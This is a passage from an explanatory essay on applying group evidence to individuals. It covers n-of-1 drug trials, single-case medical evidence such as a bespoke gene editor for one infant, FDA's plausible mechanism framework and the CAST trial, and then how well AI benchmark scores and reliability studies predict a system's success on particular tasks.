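Fisher and colleagues put more emphasis on their finding that correlations varied two to four times as much from person to person as group correlations did from occasion to occasion. They concluded that research on groups may greatly overstate how precisely it describes individuals. Hamaker and Oisín Ryan objected in a 2019 reply that this compares two different things. The variation in group correlations is a standard error, which shrinks as the group grows, so a study with four times as many people would have produced a ratio about twice as large even if people differed from one another no more than before.

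The objection invalidates the ratio, but it doesn't account for the differences between people. With about 130 readings per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.08 in the individual correlations between depressed mood and worry. The actual standard deviation was 0.21, even after Fisher and colleagues removed the influence of each reading on the next. Their finding that average scores agreed for 14 of 15 measurements is less informative, because both averages came from largely the same readings, added up in a different order.

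Studies on other topics have also found that patterns within individuals can differ from the group pattern. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* describes a study of 30 people in which the link between mood and the stress hormone cortisol differed greatly from one person to another, although mood disorders are associated with higher cortisol on average. Lundh (2023), in *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, describes a test of the "Big Five", the five dimensions on which personality questionnaires usually separate people. When researchers analysed repeated answers from single individuals, they found two, three or four dimensions, depending on the person.

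Group research can still be useful for individuals. In *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, a reply to Fisher and colleagues, Adolf and Fried argue that group results can apply to individuals once researchers account for how people differ. For example, a survey of typists with equal experience might well show that the faster ones make more errors. They add that random assignment deals with many unrecorded differences at once, so a trial can estimate a treatment's effect within the average person. They are right that a trial doesn't need ergodicity for this, but a doctor would need it, or something close to it, to assume that the patient is the same as the average person.

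### Where repetition fails

Neither statin trial could test whether the drugs prevent heart attacks and strokes, which is why doctors prescribe them. N-of-1 trials suit outcomes that come and go, such as pain or seizures, but a patient can't return to her earlier state after a heart attack and repeat the comparison. She may therefore learn from her own trial that she tolerates a drug but still have to rely on other people's trials for evidence of its benefit.

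Effects that continue into the next period distort the comparison. If a third of a 6-point benefit persisted through the following placebo period, that pair would show a difference of only 4 points. Longer washouts help, but they prolong the trial and leave the patient untreated for longer. A doctor can't reset a patient between periods, whereas someone testing an AI system can start a new run. SAMSON's months without tablets gave some protection against this problem, because lingering statin side effects should have raised the scores in those months as well as in the placebo months.

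Slow effects are harder to deal with. SAMSON used one-month periods and therefore accepted only people whose symptoms had started within two weeks, so its results may not apply to someone whose muscles began to ache after a year. A drug that takes three months to work would need periods longer than three months, and four pairs of periods would take more than two years.

The patient may also change. Randomizing the order of treatments helps protect the comparison from a steady improvement or decline during the trial, but she wants to know how the drug will affect her afterwards. Using this year's result next year assumes stationarity, so it is a case of transport from her past self to her future one. Taking part can itself change people. Howard and colleagues suggest that repeatedly starting and stopping tablets may have helped some participants by weakening their nocebo response.

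Finally, n-of-1 trials take a lot of effort for one answer. SAMSON needed specially made placebo tablets and a year of daily scores, and 11 of its 60 participants didn't finish. The weighting formula can help judge when the effort is worthwhile. With four pairs, the personal result gets a weight of 50% if true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the knee example, but only 6% if the standard deviation is half a point. In the second case, the patient could have used the population average and skipped the sixteen-week trial.

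## Case reports and knowledge of mechanisms

Doctors can't undo and repeat some treatments, such as removing a tumour or making a change to a patient's DNA that is meant to last for life. If the patient improves, the doctors have one case and no comparison group. Most rankings of medical evidence put such cases near the bottom, but a single case is sometimes enough to show that the treatment worked.

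### When one case is convincing

Small children sometimes push beads up their noses. One remedy is the "mother's kiss", in which a parent closes the child's clear nostril with a finger and blows into the child's mouth. Suppose a bead has been stuck for two days and shoots out within ten seconds of the first puff. Two days contain 17,280 intervals of ten seconds. Even if the bead was going to fall out by itself, and was equally likely to do so in any interval of that length over two days, the chance that it would do so within ten seconds of the puff is about 1 in 17,000.

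Paul Glasziou, Iain Chalmers and colleagues used this example in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (2007). They compare the effect of a treatment to a signal and the ordinary ups and downs of the patient's condition to noise. Researchers need randomization to separate a weak signal from the noise, but not a very strong one. Glasziou and colleagues suggested that confounding is unlikely to explain all of a result if the outcome is more than about ten times as frequent with treatment as without it. Few drugs come close to that ratio, which was 2.3 in Mueller and Pearl's invented trial, and aspirin in ISIS-2 cut the odds of death by less than a quarter.

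A single case is most convincing when the patient's condition was stable beforehand, the change was large and rapid, and there are few other plausible explanations. Back pain that fades over two weeks meets none of these conditions. A rapid change isn't enough on its own, since many people in the SAMSON trial felt better within days of stopping a placebo.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how plausible the treatment was to begin with. Suppose, for simplicity, that a treatment either cures this patient within a week or does nothing for her. If she recovers, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the treatment works in her:

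chance that it works, given recovery = a / (a + (1 − a) × q)

Here a is the chance we gave the treatment beforehand, and q is the chance that she would have recovered that week without it.

| Chance of recovering that week untreated (q) | Treatment had a 10% chance of working | Treatment had a 1% chance of working |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 2% |
| 10% | 53% | 9% |
| 1% | 92% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 91% |

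A stable course makes q small, and knowledge of a mechanism can raise a. But knowing the mechanism isn't enough when q is large. If half of untreated patients recover within the week, seeing a treated patient recover in that time raises the probability that the treatment worked from 50% to only 67%.

Semrau, Aidelsburger and Israel (2023), in *Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine*, argue that a control group adds nothing when the outcome without treatment is nearly certain, such as death within a short time, or when an event can only happen to treated patients.

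*Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* (2006), by Jeffrey Aronson and Manfred Hauben, describes four kinds of case report that can establish by themselves that a drug harmed someone. The drug or one of its products may turn up in the affected tissue, as when a laboratory finds that a patient's kidney stone consists of the drug. The location or pattern of the injury may point to the drug, as with an ulcer at the spot where a caustic tablet stuck in the gullet. A physical or chemical test may show the damage directly. Or the patient may have an infection from a microbe that was in the medicine, such as the live bacteria in some vaccines.

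Readers can interpret the first of these reports without knowing how common kidney stones are in untreated people, because those people's stones don't contain the drug. The report therefore shows whether the drug caused this patient's illness, which a trial leaves open. The women who sued over Lipitor had no such evidence, because diabetes looks much the same whatever caused it. But even a decisive report doesn't show how likely the next patient is to get a kidney stone.

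Reports of benefit need more caution because doctors are more likely to publish successes. If a thousand doctors each try a useless treatment on one patient who has a 1% chance of recovering anyway, about ten patients will recover. Each recovery may look remarkable to the patient's doctor, but a reader who sees only those ten reports can't use the table above without knowing about the other 990 attempts.

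### A gene editor for one infant

In May 2025, a team in Philadelphia described treating a baby, known as KJ, with a drug designed for his mutation alone. He had carbamoyl phosphate synthetase 1 (CPS1) deficiency. People with this condition lack a working liver enzyme that helps dispose of the waste from protein, so ammonia builds up in the blood and can damage the brain. *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) estimates mortality in early infancy at 50%, even with treatment. Doctors restrict protein and prescribe drugs that remove nitrogen, usually until the child can have a liver transplant, but even an ordinary infection can bring on a crisis in the meantime.

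KJ inherited a faulty copy of the gene from each parent. In one copy, a single wrong DNA letter made his cells stop building the enzyme partway through. The team made a base editor, a protein that changes one DNA letter into another without cutting both strands of the DNA. Tiny fatty particles entered his liver cells carrying the instructions for making the editor and a guide RNA that matched his mutation. The editor did not have to reach every cell, because a liver can dispose of much more ammonia once a fraction of its cells make the enzyme.

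Kiran Musunuru, Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and their colleagues had about six months to prepare. They compared candidate editors in human cells carrying the mutation, tried the best one in mice with the same mutation, and tested its safety in monkeys. They also searched for other places in the genome that the editor might change by mistake. Other research supported the steps that did not depend on KJ's mutation. For example, similar particles had already carried gene editors into the livers of patients with other diseases, and base editors had corrected liver diseases in mice.

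| Step | Evidence before treatment | Evidence in KJ |
|---|---|---|
| The mutations deprive the liver of the enzyme, so ammonia builds up | Established biology of the disease | Genetic diagnosis and high ammonia |
| The particles carry the editor into liver cells | Animals, and patients with other diseases | None directly |
| The editor corrects the mutation | Cells and mice with the same mutation | None directly, because a liver biopsy was too risky |
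| The liver disposes of more ammonia | Mice with related diseases | He tolerated more protein with less medicine |
| The editor does no serious harm elsewhere | Monkeys and laboratory searches | No serious adverse events in the first weeks |

KJ received a low dose at about seven months of age and a higher one about a month later. In the seven weeks after the first infusion, he could eat more protein while his doctors halved the dose of his nitrogen-removing drug. He also came through viral infections without a crisis. Musunuru told the NIH, in *Infant with rare, incurable disease* (2025), that the baby "just shrugged the illness off".

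This is much weaker evidence of a treatment effect than a bead leaving a nose. The improvement took weeks, during which KJ was growing and receiving intensive care. His doctors, who knew he had been treated, decided how much protein to give him and when to reduce the drug. Nobody can know how much protein he would have tolerated in those weeks without the infusions. His survival is also weak evidence, since about half of such infants survive early infancy anyway.

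The treatment probably still helped KJ. Two faulty copies of a gene don't repair themselves, and a baby who can't dispose of ammonia would not normally do better on more protein and less medicine, particularly during an infection. The size and duration of the benefit are much less certain, and seven weeks is too short to rule out harm from an unintended edit. Li and colleagues call the case a proof of principle and warn against treating it as evidence of efficacy in general. Even if we were sure that the editor had worked in KJ, a child with a different mutation would need a different guide RNA.

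### The plausible mechanism framework

A randomized trial of KJ's treatment would have been impossible, because the drug was made for one patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded to this problem in February 2026 with draft guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). The guidance covers individualized treatments, mainly gene editors and drugs that act on RNA, for genetic conditions with a known biological cause.

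According to Knobbe Martens' *FDA issues recommendations for the development of individualized therapies*, a law firm's summary, a developer must identify the abnormality that causes the disease, and the treatment must act on that abnormality or on a change close to it. The developer also needs good records of how the disease progresses in untreated patients, and must then confirm that the treatment reached or edited its target and show that patients' outcomes or the course of their disease improved. AGG's *New Frontier*, from another law firm, adds that developers need data, such as a change in a biological marker, to show that a treatment reaches its target, and that a convincing theory is not enough.

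The FDA kept the legal standard for approval, which calls for at least one adequate and well-controlled study plus confirmatory evidence. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the change is in the kind of study that can meet it. The first study in humans may supply most of the evidence, and patients' condition before treatment may serve as the comparison if the natural course of the disease "can be reasonably characterized".

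That course is the q in the formula above, so the conclusion depends on how well the records describe this patient. For a disease that always kills within months, a handful of records may be enough. For a disease with mild and severe forms, the developer has to choose a reference class, and choosing severe cases will make almost any treatment look good. Using old cases will have the same effect if ordinary care has improved since, which is presumably why the draft asks for records from the same period.

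In October 2026, the FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* proposed a way to apply evidence from one mutation to another. A developer could include several versions of an editor in one licence application if the versions treat mutations in the same gene and aim for the same result. A trade association article, MichBio's *One BLA, Multiple Variants*, explains that the developer would define in advance which parts may vary, such as the guide RNA. After approval, the developer could add versions within those limits using existing clinical evidence and new laboratory tests, and would not always need another clinical trial. Each combination of guide RNA and editor would still need its own tests for unintended edits, and changes beyond the agreed limits would need further review.

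This is transport based on a mechanism. Once two children with different mutations in the same gene each have a working copy, the remaining steps should be much the same. Finding the mutation and avoiding similar stretches of DNA will differ between them, but a laboratory can study those steps.

Ivacaftor, a drug for cystic fibrosis, helps open a faulty protein channel in patients' cells. In 2017 the FDA raised the number of mutations for which doctors could prescribe it from 10 to 33, largely because the drug had worked on the added mutations in laboratory cells. A trial for each mutation would have been very difficult because some are extremely rare.

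But tests in laboratory cells can also miss the step that a mutation disrupts. In the laboratory, ivacaftor improved channels with the G970R mutation, yet the few patients with this mutation who took it in a trial responded poorly. *G970R-CFTR Mutation (c.2908G>C) Results Predominantly in a Splicing Defect* (Fidler et al., 2021) explains why. To make the channel, a cell first copies the gene into RNA and cuts out the parts it doesn't need. The mutation disrupts that cutting, so patients make very little of the channel. The laboratory cells had received a version of the gene with those parts already removed, so they made plenty of the channel for the drug to act on.

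MichBio also points out that the October proposal does not establish that laboratory findings predict how patients will do. Other critics worry more about where the FDA will use the framework. Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe, in Penn LDI's *Refining FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), support it for mutations found in one or a few people. The February draft seems to limit it to such cases, because developers must explain why a randomized trial isn't feasible. But FDA officials have said publicly that it could extend to common diseases. Fernandez Lynch and Joffe fear that this would needlessly lower the agency's standards for those diseases.

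Some developers have the opposite worry, that the FDA will be too strict. Ropes & Gray notes that the FDA recently rejected several rare-disease treatments whose evidence lacked a randomized control group and asked for conventional trials, so it is unclear how flexible the agency will be in practice. *Do the math* (2026), by Judea Pearl and three co-authors, argues that the FDA should make more use of formal causal inference within the framework. The FDA published both documents as non-binding drafts, and took comments on the first until April 27, 2026 and on the second until November 27. In October it began a broader initiative on drugs for rare diseases.

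### CAST

A 1980s trial of heart drugs supports Fernandez Lynch and Joffe's worry about common diseases. Cardiologists knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Extra beats can set off a fatal disturbance in heart rhythm, and drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them to prevent sudden death.

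The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this reasoning in conditions that should have favoured the drugs. Before the main trial, researchers gave each patient one or more of the drugs and used heart recordings to check whether the extra beats decreased. They then randomized only patients in whom a drug had reduced the extra beats, either to continue that drug or to take a placebo. Debra Echt and colleagues reported the results for encainide and flecainide in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991), after an average of ten months of follow-up.

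| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs killed about one extra patient for every 21 who took them. A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial longer, but it also increased deaths soon after patients started it. In the first two weeks of the follow-up trial, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

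The reasoning had two gaps. First, extra beats were a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them did not repair the damage. Second, the drugs work by slowing electrical signals in the heart, and in damaged muscle a slowed signal can travel in a circle and set off the disturbance that doctors were trying to prevent. Cardiologists already knew that such drugs could sometimes disturb the rhythm, but not how often this would happen in patients whose extra beats had responded well.

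No doctor could have discovered from individual patients that the drugs were causing deaths. About 92% of the treated patients survived, and their heart recordings looked better than before. When a patient died, the obvious explanation was the heart disease. By the formula for attribution, the drugs were responsible for at least 58% of the deaths among those who took them, but nothing about a particular death would have shown whether the drugs had caused it.

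The plausible mechanism framework would probably have stopped these drugs if the FDA had applied it strictly. The drugs clearly acted on their target in each patient, but nobody had established that the target was the root cause of sudden death. A developer also could not have shown a benefit by comparing patients with their own past, because a death rate of a few per cent a year is too low for one person's survival to be evidence that a drug worked. Both problems are common in ordinary heart disease and much rarer in severe single-gene disorders, which is a good reason to keep the framework narrow.

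### Correlation and mechanism

In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that to establish that one thing causes another in medicine, scientists normally need both evidence that the two are correlated in the right way and evidence of a mechanism that connects them. Others now call this the Russo–Williamson thesis.

Defenders of the thesis argue that each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. Two things can be correlated because they share a cause, and evidence of a mechanism linking them helps to rule that out. A real mechanism may have no overall effect if another cancels it, or may do harm overall, as in CAST, and a correlation in suitable data would reveal that. Defenders often cite Ignaz Semmelweis, who in 1847 made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in chlorinated lime. Deaths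 from childbed fever fell from 11.4% of mothers in 1846 to 1.3% in 1848, but many doctors remained unconvinced until germ theory explained the result.

The example is a problem for the thesis if we read the thesis as advice. Mortality fell about ninefold, close to Glasziou and colleagues' threshold, and handwashing took little effort. Doctors who waited for a mechanism before adopting it let women die whom they could have saved.

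Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, raises a similar objection in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning in Health Care Decision Making* (2011). Doctors have rightly accepted many treatments without knowing how they worked. Aspirin was sold for over seventy years before John Vane explained how it relieves pain. Howick also points out that mechanistic reasoning has often led doctors to harmful treatments, including the drugs in CAST, so requiring a mechanism could add errors as well as remove them.

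Defenders reply that the thesis requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, not its details. A large, careful trial can supply this evidence too, because it makes bias and chance unlikely and so leaves a causal connection as the best explanation. That answers the objection about aspirin, but it also makes the thesis much weaker, because a doctor who already has a good trial learns little from being told to look for both kinds of evidence.

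Howick has the better case when a large trial is possible and the claim is about an average. But a trial average may not apply to one particular person, and for a patient like KJ there is no trial, so doctors' detailed knowledge of the mechanism may be the main basis for any prediction.

### Following a pathway in one patient

Howick accepts mechanistic reasoning only when we know the whole chain from the treatment to an outcome that matters to the patient, and when we allow for mechanisms being complex and working only some of the time. The reasoning that CAST tested stopped at the heart recording, one step before the outcome that mattered.

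A long chain of mechanisms can easily fail even if each step is plausible. If a treatment depends on five independent steps, and each has a 90% chance of working in this patient, the whole chain has a 59% chance (0.9⁵). If each step has a 99% chance, the chain has a 95% chance. Predictions from mechanism are more reliable for a single-gene disease because the chain is short and researchers have tested most of it separately.

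A missing step in a mechanism is easier to interpret than a complete chain of steps. Codeine, for example, relieves pain mainly because a liver enzyme called CYP2D6 converts some of it into morphine. Some people have no working copy of the gene for this enzyme, so a genetic test can show that a patient is unlikely to get much relief from codeine, however well the drug performed on average in a trial. A normal result doesn't show that codeine will relieve her pain, since other steps may fail and some pain responds poorly to morphine. Similarly, the absence of one support factor can be enough to predict that an intervention will fail.

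It also matters which steps doctors can measure in the patient. A measurement late in the chain is more useful than an early one, because a good result means the earlier steps must have worked. For people taking ivacaftor, doctors can measure the salt in their sweat, which falls when the faulty channel starts working. This test would have revealed the problem with G970R even if nobody knew about RNA. KJ's doctors could not see the edit in his liver, but they could measure his ammonia levels and how much protein he tolerated, which were closer to what mattered for his health.

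Such measurements track only the pathway the treatment was meant to affect. CAST measured the extra beats in every patient, but the harm came by another route. Doctors therefore also need to look for a treatment's other effects in the places where they would show up. For KJ, tests in monkeys and laboratory searches did part of this. They could not cover everything, because an unintended edit might cause cancer many years later. His doctors would then again have only one case, and would find it hard to tell whether the treatment was to blame unless the tumour's DNA contained a change characteristic of the editor.

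## AI benchmark scores and the tasks behind the average

A benchmark score of 90% can describe a model's accuracy on the benchmark's own tasks or estimate its accuracy on a wider population of similar tasks. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". The report summarizes *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a statistical guide by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026).

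A benchmark score has a different margin of error as a measure of performance on the benchmark's own tasks than as an estimate of performance on similar tasks. Suppose a system solves 90 of 100 tasks. If those tasks are a random sample from a much larger collection, the 95% interval for the system's success rate on the whole collection runs from about 84% to 96%. Two systems can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without good evidence that they would differ on similar tasks.

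A company's own tasks are a third population. If they are long and untidy while the benchmark's tasks are short and neat, neither figure applies directly, and the company faces the same transportability problem as a hospital applying the results of a trial from another country.

### Two systems that both score 90%

Even an average score from exactly the right population doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. Suppose one system has a 90% chance of success on every task, while another always solves 90% of tasks and never solves the rest. Both average 90%. If the company picks a task at random and runs it repeatedly, the first system will fail about one run in ten, while the second has a 10% chance of failing every run.

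| Chance on a random task | Fails at random | Fails on fixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on one run | 90% | 90% |
| Succeeds ten times in a row | 35% | 90% |
| Succeeds at least once in ten runs | Over 99.9% | 90% |
| Succeeds on one of two runs but not the other | 18% | 0% |

One run per task isn't enough to tell the two systems apart, because a randomly chosen task has a 90% chance of success with either. Rerunning the failed tasks distinguishes them, since the system that fails at random will solve about nine in ten of those tasks and the other will solve none.

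If the company can easily check each result, it should prefer the system with random failures, because a second attempt brings the success rate to 99%. The system with fixed failures is better for one job done every night with nobody watching, because a single trial run will show whether it can do that job.

Reruns also reduce uncertainty about the wider population, but only if failures are random. With ten runs on each of the 100 tasks, the margin of error for the randomly failing system shrinks from about 6 points to 2. It stays at 6 for the other system, because all the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the benchmark, and only adding more tasks can reduce it.

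Real systems fall between these extremes. NIST describes two sets of questions, word problems about small tables and questions about whether logical arguments are valid, on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. The models' results were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but varied more from one table question to the next. Their failures were therefore closer to the fixed kind on the table questions and closer to the random kind on the logic questions.

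### What resetting leaves out

A software tester can restore a system's files, clear its memory and start the same task again without a washout period. She can also run hundreds of copies at once. If she gives two systems the same task from the same starting point, she can observe both outcomes for one case, which Holland said nobody could do for a patient. The main remaining obstacle is chance variation between runs, which she can also measure.

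But a deployed system doesn't usually start afresh. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that small errors in the notes and files a system keeps can build up over a long session. When Microsoft released a preview of its Bing chatbot in 2023, the chatbot behaved more strangely as conversations went on, so Microsoft limited their length. A thousand runs of the first ten minutes would not have revealed this. Companies also move databases, revise documents and update the programs that a system depends on.

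Resetting also obscures how much damage a mistake could do in deployment. If a system deletes a test database, it fails one run and the tester restores the database, but a company may not be able to restore a live one.

### Reliability and accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues measured the reliability of AI agents, systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in several steps. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks for a general assistant, and τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

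Each agent attempted each task five times. Further runs used reworded instructions, rearranged data, or simulated faults such as tools that failed to respond. After finishing a task, the agent had to state how confident it was that it had succeeded.

| Property | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome | Modest at best, with no reliable improvement |
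| Robustness to faults and new formats | Accuracy with the change, divided by normal accuracy | Close to the maximum for most models |
| Robustness to rewording | The same ratio | Varied widely between models |
| Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | Noticeably better in recent models |
| Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures | Generally better on τ-bench, but not on GAIA |

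The measure of consistency uses p, the share of runs on a task that succeed:

consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if half of them succeed. The system that always fails on the same tasks therefore scores 1. The system that succeeds nine times in ten on every task has a true score of 0.64, though with five runs per task its measured score would average about 0.71.

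An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1. Reliable failure may therefore partly explain why smaller models in the study were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to approach a task.

Reliability rose only slightly as accuracy improved. Over 24 months of model releases, a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The score somewhat understates progress because about a fifth of it measures robustness to faults and new formats, which had little room to improve. Consistency had plenty of room to improve but stayed low even in much more accurate models.

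The study covers only two benchmarks, each with one set of supporting software, and newer models have appeared since. It still gives companies good reason not to assume that an agent with a higher score will do the same thing twice. Rabanser and colleagues add that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant, since a person checks its work, but could be unacceptable working alone.

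### Ability and difficulty

Reruns help with tasks that somebody has already tried and graded. To forecast success on a new task, researchers often turn to item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each system an ability and each task a difficulty on the same scale:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If a system's ability equals a task's difficulty, the system has a 50% chance of solving the task. If ability is 2 points higher than difficulty, the chance is 88%, and if it is 2 points lower, the chance is 12%. A statistician starts with a record of which systems solved which tasks, then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record. A task that only the strongest systems solve gets a high difficulty.

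The formula assumes that a task hard for one system is hard for all of them. It also estimates ability only from how many tasks a system solved, so it would give both 90% systems the same ability and, on each task, the same chance of success. Repeated runs would show these forecasts were wrong.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar formula to the average scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its version multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by a slope for each benchmark, because scores rise more gradually with ability when a benchmark's tasks differ widely in difficulty. The formula worked well for most benchmarks with enough data. But some of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. A single ability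 score would mislead a company that needed one of these skills in particular.

### Forecasting success on a new task

Researchers cannot estimate a task's difficulty from results if no system has tried it. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) instead estimated difficulty from a task's description and related material, using four coding benchmarks. They had a language model rate each task on features such as how much specialist knowledge it required, then trained a statistical model to predict difficulty from these ratings and other summaries of the text.

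They judged the forecasts by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

| Basis of the forecast | New tasks from a familiar benchmark | Tasks from a new benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate on other tasks | 0.66–0.73 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Ability and estimated difficulty | 0.74–0.84 | 0.67–0.74 |
| Ability and difficulty fitted to the actual results | 0.92–0.95 | 0.91 |

The first row is above 0.5 because stronger agents succeed more often, which a forecaster can know without looking at the task. The second row shows how much the task's details add. The third row is an upper limit for this kind of formula, since it uses the results it is supposed to predict.

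The best forecasts also used each task's correct solution and the tests for checking it, which a company usually doesn't have for a job that nobody has done. When the language model rated tasks from the problem statement alone, the AUC on familiar benchmarks was between 0.71 and 0.79, and on one benchmark the forecasts were no better than using the agent's average.

Forecasting was much easier when only the agent was new than when the tasks were new, as they would be for a company with a new job. An agent combines a language model with supporting software, and Ge and colleagues could forecast results for new combinations with an AUC of about 0.92 to 0.93 if they had seen each part separately.

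Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems on a Benchmark?*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to estimate what share of a benchmark's questions an AI system would answer correctly. They gave the model the system's name, a few public facts about the system and some sample questions. On seven benchmarks, the estimates explained 50% to 89% of the true differences in accuracy between systems.

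Claude was much worse at judging the difficulty of individual questions than the strength of systems. On four of five large benchmarks, its estimates explained 69% to 91% of the differences between systems. The exception was a benchmark of factual recall. Claude's difficulty ratings explained only 7% to 42% of the differences between questions, so they gave little help in finding the questions that a strong system would get wrong.

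Shan and colleagues found that an estimate from Claude was about as accurate as grading four to eight of the system's own answers, although for one of their two sets of benchmarks the uncertainty ran from zero to ten. They combined the two kinds of evidence with a simple formula:

prediction = (correct answers so far + 4 × starting estimate) / (answers so far + 4)

The starting estimate is Claude's figure moved a quarter of the way towards 50%, so a figure of 90% becomes 80%. If the system then gets three of its first four answers right, the prediction is 77.5%, halfway between 80% and the observed 75%. The weighting and the numbers are the same as in the n-of-1 trial of the knee drug.

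Those seven benchmarks and all the systems tested on them came out before Claude's training data ended, so the data may have included some of the results. On eight benchmarks released later, Claude ordered only 2 percentage points more pairs of systems correctly than a rule that ranks newer systems higher, and the difference could have been chance. A company's private tasks are more like those later benchmarks, so the company would do better to grade a system's work on a dozen of them than to ask a language model for a forecast.

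Shan and colleagues developed their method for a contest run from Stanford. Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* explains that entrants submit a program that predicts the probability that a particular system will answer a particular question correctly. The questions come from benchmarks the entrants have not seen. The program makes a forecast before seeing any of the system's graded answers on a benchmark, and again after seeing up to 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 of them. The contest ranks entrants by Brier score, and a program that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

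In trial runs, the version that started from Claude's estimates scored 0.199 before the first answer. Someone who knew only that a system would get about 73% of questions right would score about the same by giving that figure for every question. The contest accepted entries until 20 November 2026, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open*, and no final results had appeared by early December.

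Whole-benchmark scores are far more predictable. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model explained over 90% of the variation. Their method predicted hidden scores with a typical error of 4.6 percentage points. That is not much worse than the measurement error, since a model's score can change by 1 to 3 points when someone repeats the test and by over 5 points with other testing software.

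A model's average score is easier to predict than its result on a single task, because the peculiarities of individual tasks largely cancel out. A company can therefore use a predicted average to plan for a thousand varied tasks, but if it has one important task, it still has to test the model on that task.

### Whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest

A company may choose a benchmark by its label, such as "reasoning" or "bias". Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested such labels by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what their designers said they measured and compared how each one ranked the models. If the labels are informative, two bias benchmarks should rank the models in a similar order and agree less with a reasoning benchmark. The main analysis covered 48 benchmarks, after they removed those with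 formatting problems and those that barely separated the top models from the middling ones.

Scores on benchmarks for abilities such as knowledge and reasoning generally agreed, often as strongly between benchmarks with different labels as between those with the same label. But scores on safety benchmarks that shared a label, such as bias or refusing harmful requests, often agreed weakly or not at all.

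The form of a test sometimes affected rankings more than its subject did. Benchmarks that used a language model to grade written answers tended to produce similar rankings, whatever their subject. Rankings for gender bias and racial bias on the same benchmark were also more alike than rankings for gender bias on two different benchmarks.

BBQ, a widely used test of bias, is an example of a benchmark with a misleading label. One question describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may choose the man because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly about missing information. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new models.

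Correlations between rankings are limited evidence about what a test measures. Newer models may be better at both reasoning and recalling facts because developers improved both, so the scores would rise together even if the skills were separate. Weak agreement between bias benchmarks may mean that bias takes several unrelated forms rather than that the tests are bad. Desai and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. Whichever explanation for the weak agreement is right, a bank could not rely on a good "bias" score to predict how a system would treat its loan applicants, and would have to test it on loan applications.

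### The case for releasing results task by task

Averages hide many of these problems. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers who publish a score should also publish the questions, the test conditions, and each model's answers and marks. To show that this is practical, the paper introduces an archive called OpenEval, with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

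One of their examples is a set of questions meant to test simple deduction. Each gives a few facts, such as that sheep are afraid of mice and that Jessica is a sheep, and then asks what one of the animals is afraid of. The researchers grouped questions that the same models tended to get right, and found that the groups largely corresponded to which animal was the correct answer. One group contained all 240 questions whose answer was "sheep" and no others. Models' scores therefore depended partly on which animals they were inclined to name, which could not be seen from an average score.

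Task-level results can also expose faulty questions. If models that do well on the rest of a benchmark tend to fail a question that weaker models pass, the answer key may be wrong or the wording ambiguous.

A company could use the same data to calculate a success rate for tasks like its own. This is subgroup analysis, and searching hundreds of small groups of tasks for one on which a favoured system excels would be as misleading as the analysis by star sign in ISIS-2.

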